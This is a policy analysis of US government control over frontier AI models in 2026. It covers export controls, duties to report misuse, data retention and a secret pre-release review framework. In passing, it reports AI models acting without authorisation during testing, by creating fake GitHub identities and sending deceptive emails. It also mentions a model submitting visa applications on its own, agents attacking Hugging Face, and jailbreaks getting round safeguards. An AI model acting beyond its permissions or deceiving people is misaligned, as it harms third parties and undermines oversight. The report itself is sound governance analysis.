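An agency can still get results from a power whose legal basis is doubtful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that used Fable, asked a court to throw out the order on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The department withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had complied at once and negotiated. It was losing business every day that its best models were offline, so even a lawsuit it expected to win could have cost more than agreeing to tolerable terms. Anthropic would face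 the same choice if Commerce reimposed the controls.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials could also use power over access to win arguments unrelated to a model's safety. The government was already in such an argument with Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026, after the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan report that no American company had received this designation before.

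The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. On 28 August a federal judge in California, Judge Lin, ruled one of them unlawful. She wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks (reported in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

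The California ruling directly supports the worry, since the judge found that officials had used a security power to punish a company for its opinions. The appeals court's decision limits that support. A company that refuses certain military uses may create a real problem for an army that depends on its product, and the majority thought the Pentagon was entitled to respond.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier dispute also influenced the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials complained to Axios that the company had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat", though the expert's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models.

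Other facts suggest that the concern about security was genuine. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Officials said they singled out the company because no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". The controls also ended after 18 days without any known concession on surveillance or weapons, although Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's designations were still going on. Ending the controls gave up leverage that officials could have used in that dispute.

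The export controls therefore look more like a hasty response to a security warning, made harsher by distrust, than an attempt to win the Pentagon's argument by other means. But nothing in the 30 June letter would prevent a later official from trying to do that. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by a British defence think tank, argues that a company negotiating alone after being labelled a supply chain risk has little power to refuse what the government asks. An official could put pressure on the company without mentioning weapons or surveillance in a letter, if the company suspected that its answer on those subjects might affect how strictly Commerce read its commitments.

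## Reporting malicious activity to the government

To report malicious activity to the government, Anthropic has to find it among millions of ordinary conversations, decide whether it is serious enough to report, and choose what to send, to which agency and how quickly. Lutnick's letter of 30 June covers all this in a few words. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson summarised the promise as informing the government of "any malicious activity". If officials read it that broadly, a wrong choice at any step could put Anthropic in breach.

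### From an alert to a report

Suppose that someone uses Claude to plan a break-in at a hospital's computer network. A report would go through five steps:

1. Software flags one or more of the conversations as possible misuse.
2. The company decides whether the activity is malicious and serious enough to report.
3. It chooses what to send, which could be a summary of the technique, the full conversations or the user's name.
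4. It chooses a recipient and a deadline. CAISI would want to know about a new jailbreak, the FBI would want the name, and the hospital needs a warning.
5. The recipient decides what to do with the report, such as opening an investigation or passing it to other agencies.

Malicious activity is hardest to detect when an attacker splits the work into harmless-looking pieces. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and neither question would justify a report by itself.

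In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account, but it was wrong not to tell the police. Police allege that the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

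O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to reveal a target, a means and a time to be referred. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The looser criteria will probably also lead to more police referrals of people who were writing fiction or venting.

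Anthropic makes similar judgements. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas and the company reported her, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two voluntary referrals to the police within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

### What companies promised before June 2026

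The Future of Life Institute catalogued what the leading developers had promised to tell governments and what they had published about misuse. For the American companies, with entries up to October 2025, it found:

| Company | Promise to notify a government | Public reports on misuse of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will tell a US government body if a model needs more than its ASL-2 safeguards, a lower tier of protection | Two, in March and August 2025 |
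| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to share information if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety | One, in January 2025 |
| OpenAI | None found | Eight, from February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Meta | None found | None on frontier models, though it reports on its social platforms |
| xAI | None found | None found |

Both promises cover what a model can do but not what a particular user does with it. The catalogue lists no promise by any of these companies to report malicious users to a government. OpenAI went further in February 2026, when O'Leary told the Canadian government that the company would keep strengthening its rules for referring potentially violent users to the police. The threat reports describe users, including hackers and propagandists working for foreign states, but each company chose which cases to publish and when. Anthropic,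 Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The institute could not establish how much they used this arrangement.

Chinese developers of generative AI have already been legally required since 2023 to report users' misuse to the authorities and remove unlawful content. The institute describes this as a system more for controlling information than for preventing catastrophes. A duty to report "malicious" users can serve different purposes, depending on what the government considers malicious.

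The United States has no comparable law. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes only general duties that sometimes apply to AI companies. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data.

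In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the directive was prompted by an Anthropic test model that submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The directive concerns what models do on their own, so it does not settle what a company must report about its users.

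### What "any malicious activity" leaves open

A company that promises to report any malicious activity cannot choose which cases to report. Suppose one user asks Claude to help guess a roommate's password, a second uses it to write fraudulent emails, and a third uses it to map a power grid's control systems for a foreign army. Anthropic's own wording covers "significant" misuse patterns, so the company would report the third user, perhaps the second, and surely not the first. Under the broad reading, it would report all three because all are acting maliciously.

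Under the broad reading, it is also unclear whether an attempt counts if the filters blocked it, or whether a suspicious question counts if the user never acted on it. Anthropic has promised to notify officials "quickly", which is vaguer than the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for a critical safety incident. It is unclear how hard the company must look for malicious activity. Lutnick's letter also commits Anthropic to detecting security risks proactively, but that could refer to flaws in its safeguards rather than criminals among its customers.

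Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments have not been made public, so the two sides may have settled some of these points privately. That would help Anthropic, but its customers still could not tell which conversations might reach an official or what that official could do with them.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious conversations are rare, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that 100 out of 100 million conversations are malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

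True alerts: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alerts: 0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alert in a thousand is real. If an employee needs ten minutes to check each one, checking all of the roughly 100,000 alerts takes almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that. The bigger problem is that its staff would read about 100,000 innocent conversations to find 99 malicious ones.

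Someone must therefore set a threshold. A stricter setting might catch 80 of the 100 malicious conversations and wrongly flag 0.001 percent of the rest, or about 1,000. Roughly one alert in 14 would then be real, but the detector would miss 20 malicious conversations instead of one. That may be acceptable if the 20 are clumsy attempts at fraud, but much less so if one of them is a plan to make a pathogen, so a sensible company would use different thresholds for different dangers.

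A second check with the same accuracy would leave 98 true alerts and only 100 false ones if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a security researcher testing her own network as an attacker.

The filters that block requests to Fable 5 would be a poor trigger for reports. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to catch many requests that are probably harmless. A user whose request is blocked still gets an answer from an older model, but a mistaken report could lead to an investigation, so reporting should require much stronger evidence than blocking.

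### How banks and online services report

American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals can avoid that rule by making several smaller deposits. Since 1996, banks have also filed suspicious activity reports, which cover anything a bank considers suspicious. Regulators left the word vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid. Banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury that passes them to law enforcement.

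Online services have a narrower duty to report child abuse material, described in detail in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit. A provider that knows of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and preserve the evidence. NCMEC forwards every report to federal law enforcement.

| | Banks | Online services | Anthropic |
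|---|---|---|---|
| What must they report? | Activity that the bank considers suspicious | Apparent child abuse material that the provider knows about | Malicious activity, with no public definition |
| Must they search for it? | In effect, yes, because regulators can fine a bank without proper monitoring | No | Unclear |
| Who receives the report? | FinCEN | NCMEC | "Appropriate government counterparts", in Anthropic's words |
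| What can follow from silence? | Fines | Penalties, which may be criminal | Loss of access to the models |

Child abuse material is easier to identify than a cyberattack. Providers compare each image's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal images, and possessing such an image is itself a crime. No such list exists for requests to an AI model. A software owner and a thief can use identical words to ask a model to find a flaw in the software. Anthropic's task is therefore closer to that of a bank, which has to judge whether a transaction is suspicious, and banks' experience with vague reporting duties is not encouraging.

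### Crying wolf

A heavy penalty for failing to report can produce so many reports that they become useless. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006; final version 2011) presented the first formal model of this problem. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that later turns out to be money laundering, but does not fine it for reporting an honest customer. The bank also cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns little beyond the fact that the bank filed one.

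Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks are right nine times out of ten. The checks flag 90 cases of laundering and 90 honest transfers. The other 820 transfers look innocent, but 10 of them are laundering. If the bank reports only the 180 flagged transfers, half of its reports are correct and investigators can focus their search on those transfers.

Whether the bank stops there depends on the fine. It will also report an innocent-looking transfer if

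chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of a report

The chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering is 10 in 820, or 1 in 82. If the government uncovers half of all unreported laundering, the chance of a fine for not reporting one of these transfers is 1 in 164. If filing a report costs $100, the bank does not report them when the fine is below $16,400. Above that level, it reports all 1,000 transfers. Investigators then know only that one transfer in ten is laundering, which they already knew.

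A fine can also be too low. If checking costs $10 per transfer, it is cheaper for the bank not to check at all when the fine is below about $620. With a fine between the two levels, the bank checks its transfers and reports only those that look suspicious.

Takáts compared the model with American data. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and banks filed far more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. That fits the theory, although prosecutors may also have had other priorities. However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections in Italy led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on companies can therefore improve reporting, especially if the authorities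 look at how a company makes its decisions instead of only punishing the cases it missed.

Anthropic faces a much larger penalty than a typical bank. Suppose another block would cost it $500 million and each unreported alert has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The expected cost of not reporting an alert is then $500. If a report costs $100, Anthropic does best to send officials all 100,000 alerts from the earlier example, even though only 99 are real.

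Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage them from filing weak ones. Anthropic may face a similar deterrent, since a business that learns of a mistaken report may take its work elsewhere, but this deterrent disappears if the reports stay secret. In November, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Lower liability should bring out incidents that companies would otherwise hide, but if agencies did the same for reports about users, it would also reduce the deterrent to filing weak ones.

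### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government and its agents. It does not restrict private companies acting on their own, so it does not stop Anthropic from scanning its customers' conversations and giving the government what it finds. But if the government directed or encouraged the scan, a court may treat it as a government search. Without a warrant or another legal justification, the court could then bar prosecutors from using the evidence.

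In *Ackerman*, a filter at the internet provider AOL matched one of an email's four attached images to a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. Officials may repeat a search that a private company has already made, but this analyst had gone further than AOL. The judges also ruled that NCMEC, although legally a private corporation, counts as part of the government because Congress largely funds it and gives it special law enforcement powers. NCMEC had therefore carried out a government search. When the case returned to the Tenth Circuit in *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the judges noted that their first decision had left hard questions open, including whether people lose Fourth Amendment protection when they entrust information to a company.

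Courts have been more lenient towards companies that search for their own reasons. Under the test the Tenth Circuit applied in *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025), a company becomes a government agent only if the government knew of the search and accepted it, and the company meant to help the police rather than pursue its own ends. Chatstep, a chatroom service, had scanned images because it feared for its reputation, its users and its advertising, so its search was private. The judges cited a similar 2023 ruling about Facebook and stressed that Congress does not require providers to search.

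Anthropic has good arguments under this test. It published reports on misuse in March and August 2025, well before the June letter, and it has obvious business reasons to keep criminals off its service. Chatstep waited about a year after NCMEC first emailed it before registering to send reports, which made it hard to claim that NCMEC had coerced it. Anthropic, however, agreed to its terms to end a government block on its best models. If it then began a new kind of scan because officials wanted one, a defendant could plausibly argue that the government had compelled the search.

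Officials who want evidence they can use in court therefore have a reason to require reports without requiring searches, as Congress did for child abuse material. They should also be careful about what they open. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation that no employee has read, an official who reads all of it may go further than the company did, as NCMEC's analyst did with the unopened images. Having someone at Anthropic read the conversation first lowers that risk, but it also reduces the customer's privacy somewhat.

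These problems matter less when nobody expects a trial. If the government only wants to warn a hospital or learn how a foreign spy agency works, it often needs to know the technique but not the user's name.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

A company can detect a pattern across several conversations only if it keeps some record of them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began storing prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Spying and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests.

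The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. It changed nothing for ordinary consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation when, for example, the software flags it for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

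Axios reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote in a risk report that it could pose "real risks to our business success". Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because they have to control who sees their clients' information. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August OpenAI announced a competing system that would send the company a narrow safety signal without showing it the customer's prompts or the model's answers.

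Within three months Anthropic offered a compromise. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in a cloud account the customer controls. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns, but it sends its alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without any stored data. For everyone else, the default in November was still to store data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

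The security argument for keeping records is strong. Anthropic reports that it has seen thieves use business customers' stolen passwords, which it finds hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. Thirty days is also fairly short, and a patient attacker could wait longer than that. The effect on privacy depends mostly on who can read the records. For most people, having a stored conversation scanned automatically and then deleted is a modest intrusion, though a law firm may reasonably disagree. Passing the conversation to the government is far more serious, and a company could keep records for scanning without agreeing to share them with the government.

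The new system sends alerts to the customer, so it works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's password, for example, the bank receives the alert and can lock the account. The system is less effective against a customer who is planning an attack, because the attacker receives the alert. Anthropic limits that danger by choosing which organisations are eligible for the interim arrangement, and it can withdraw the arrangement after misuse.

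The compromise also makes it harder for Anthropic to keep its promise to the government. If a customer's employee uses Fable to plan a cyberattack, Anthropic's software may detect it without anyone at Anthropic learning of it. Under the rule for child abuse material, a provider has to report only what it knows, so Anthropic could argue that it had nothing to report. An official who takes "any malicious activity" literally might answer that Anthropic had designed its system to avoid knowing.

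## Release protocols: government testing and a say in who gets access

The letter that ended the export controls on Anthropic also commits the company to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases. A release protocol is an agreed set of steps between the end of a model's training and its general release. Four other developers have testing agreements with the government. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for the most capable models but has not published it.

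### Five steps to a release

Suppose a company has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A full protocol would run like this:

1. The company gives government testers early access to the model.
2. The testers measure what it can do and try to break the safeguards that the public version will have.
3. Officials reach a finding on how dangerous the model is and what the company should fix.
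4. A first group of users, such as banks and electricity companies, gets the model and uses it to repair their own systems.
5. The company releases the model to everyone.

Early access, tests and a finding give the government information. If it also has a say in who gets the model first and when it is released, it can influence the company's sales. Until June 2026, the American arrangements mostly gave the government information.

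### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with three more developers (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

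CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may also supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. These versions help because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. A tester who asks the public version for attack code might learn only that the filter works, while a criminal who later finds a jailbreak would get the code.

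The public descriptions of the agreements mention testing and research but no power over release, so a company could apparently hear CAISI's concerns and launch anyway. The public has also learned less about this work over time. Reuters found that the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from a government website, and the Commerce Department did not immediately explain why (ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). At the end of June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter from the senator citing reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

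### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 added a classified threshold and gave the government a role in choosing a model's first users. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies the threshold, and the director of NIST has only a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls having an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI a significant choice.

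Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't test its own model and compare the score with a published number. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with strong cyber skills to expect to ask the government whether the order covers them.

A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model instead of 30, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may then have the model before the public does. If a company submits a model on 1 September, its partners might get it on 1 October and ordinary customers some weeks later.

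The order also says developers will be able to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". It does not say who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

Section 3(c) of the White House order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it protects companies less than it seems to. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves the authority that other laws give federal departments. Ten days after the order, Commerce used an export control law against Anthropic, so officials could block a model without relying on Section 3(c).

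### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the government blocked Anthropic's models. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

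OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE.

The episode also revealed gaps in the order. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that nobody had defined when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they end. It proposes a maximum period, after which the company may release the model by default. Officials who wanted more time would then have to act, whereas currently a cautious company waits for permission. However, a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

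### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but the official would not describe the contents and said that the White House would not necessarily share things with everyone just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with a group of companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details.

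Some of the terms have leaked, and the fullest account is in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several parts of the administration will review them. The reviewers will keep each model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail.

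#### What the lawsuit brought out

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It first received 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

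On 30 October the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). But it had to supply an index of what it was withholding, and the index is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes its contents:

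- "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identifies as the record on its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages show officials were still clearing partners more than six weeks after they finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose customers and officials approve them. In June, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. The word "cleared" implies that officials could have refused.

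The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for information classified to protect national security. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified things. Someone may have classified all or part of the document later, or the official may have spoken loosely. As far as is known, the court has not ruled on whether the exemptions apply.

### What a company can refuse

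On paper, a developer can decline every step. The practical cost of declining depends on what officials might do next.

| Step | May the company refuse? | What might refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Yes, though Anthropic has promised it for some models | Officials first see the model after its release, and may react to a problem as harshly as they did with Fable 5 |
| Tests | Yes, in whole or in part | Officials may assume the worst about abilities they could not measure |
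| Finding | It can dispute the finding, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered | Delay, and an argument about a benchmark the company may not be able to see |
| First users | It can object to the government's choices | Officials may refuse to clear its customers or ask for a longer preview |
| General release | Yes, it can launch without waiting for a green light | A letter imposing export controls, or a worse relationship with a large customer |

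A company that cares only about money will wait for the government if

cost of waiting < chance of a block × cost of a block

If waiting 30 days would cost a developer $60 million in sales and a block would cost $500 million, waiting is cheaper when the chance of a block is above 12 percent. Before 12 June 2026, a developer could reasonably have put that chance close to zero, because Commerce had never used export controls to shut off access to an AI model. After the Anthropic case, 12 percent no longer looked high, so officials could make a polite request to OpenAI two weeks later without threatening anything.

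Anthropic has more to lose than the other companies by refusing, because Lutnick made its access depend on keeping its commitments, which include cooperating on releases.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the administration now runs what is in effect a licensing system, because it sets the standards that models must meet, decides who gets them early and determines when the public may have them. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He objects to a president having this power without a statute, published rules or court review.

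People with different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval system and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

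The administration's answer is in the order, which describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims mandatory licensing. Releasing a model without a review does not violate the order, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a statute. But courts can act only if someone sues, and both Anthropic and OpenAI chose to negotiate. Lutnick also weakened the administration's position by saying publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "approve" Fable 5.

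For the leading developers of closed models, the events of June and July worked much like licensing, and in some ways were worse. A licensing law normally specifies what an applicant must show, how long a decision will take and where to appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no deadline to hold officials to. The government's power is also less secure than a licensing agency's, because it depends partly on export controls that may not cover remote access.

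The evidence since August is thinner because little of it is public. If a developer declined the review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary. Ropes & Gray warned in June that the order's arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations", and the clearances up to September suggest this is happening.

### Smaller developers and open models

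Smaller companies complain that their largest competitors helped write rules that the smaller firms cannot read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same point about open-source developers, most of whom were left out of the preview.

Knowing about the review in advance can save a developer a lot of money. A large developer that knows how the review works can submit a model a month early and keep its launch date. A start-up that finds out in launch week that its model is covered might have to wait the full 30 days. If it spends $5 million a month, the delay costs it $5 million before lost sales, and it may also lose customers to whoever launches first.

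The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption could help smaller companies, many of which publish their weights, by sparing them the delay. But some of them told Nolan they fear it will hurt them. A bank choosing between two models may prefer one that the government has reviewed, even if the review found nothing useful, and developers of open models do not know whether they could request a review.

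The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Nolan notes that the policy also exempts the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have had little reason to volunteer for an American review.

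The rules also affect companies that build products on other companies' AI models, because they have to plan around release dates they cannot predict. Arthur Rothrock runs one such company, Legion LegalTech, the customer that challenged the export controls on Fable in court. He supported Protect Democracy's suit in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026).

### What government testers can add

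The NSA can bring knowledge that no company has. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a power station, the company's testers can confirm that the flaw is real. An intelligence agency may also know that foreign hackers are already looking for a way into that type of power station, which makes fixing the flaw much more urgent.

Government testers, such as those at CAISI, also don't share a developer's incentive to read an ambiguous result as reassuring so that a launch can go ahead. But independent testing still misses problems. Officials helped test Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around its safeguards within days.

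Early access can give defenders time to repair their systems. Suppose a model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers can fix 20 a day. A 30-day head start lets them fix all 600 before attackers get the model, while a 10-day head start leaves 400 unfixed at launch.

The head start works only if the people who can fix the flaws hear about them. During the government's own 30 days, trusted partners may not have the model yet, so officials have to pass on what they find. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July, collects flaws and decides which are most urgent. The NSA has mixed incentives because it also breaks into foreign networks and may want to keep a useful flaw secret.

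Testing also carries risks. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing their cyber skills, Nolan reports. Mythos 5 accounted for 17. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. American testers who receive models with weakened safeguards must pay for secure places to run them and people to watch them.

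#### CAISI's budget

CAISI has little money. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's total funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year. A bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million, the most a House committee's ceiling allowed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* quotes an expert who thinks this would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

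If five developers each submit four models a year, the government would have to do 20 reviews. CAISI could spend at most $750,000 on each, and only by giving up its other work, such as testing foreign models and developing standards. Developers also tend to launch models at about the same time, so several reviews might overlap.

CAISI may find it harder to get staff than money. Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. The NSA has far greater resources, which is one argument for giving it the lead. But a well-funded CAISI would better serve companies that want a technical discussion of their safeguards and a public that wants to read the results.

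### What outsiders cannot check

Some secrecy is reasonable. A published benchmark would reveal to foreign governments what American intelligence agencies consider dangerous, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. A list of trusted partners would also show hackers which companies have a powerful model worth stealing. Protect Democracy accepts part of this argument and does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

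Publishing the length of a review, the grounds for extending it and the procedure for choosing partners seems much less likely to help an attacker. Without this information, a rejected customer can't tell whether officials had a security concern or favoured a competitor. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly clears the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a new model before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders currently have no way to rule it out.

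Safety researchers have a more technical objection. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that evaluators cannot know whether the government's review tests for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so they may duplicate the government's work or recommend safeguards that conflict with its requirements.

The complaint contrasts this secrecy with the disclosures that followed the attack. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. That analysis showed that some 700 agents had taken part. Other developers could use both sets of findings to look for similar behaviour in their own systems, but they cannot learn anything comparable from a government review whose results are not published.

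Allied governments are also unsure of their status under the framework. Axios could not determine whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

### Models that only the company uses

Release protocols take effect late, when a company may already have been using the model internally for months. Suppose a company's staff begin using a new model in April, the company submits it to the government on 1 August, and the public gets access in September. For the first four months, the model may write the company's software, run experiments and have access to internal systems before any government tester has seen it.

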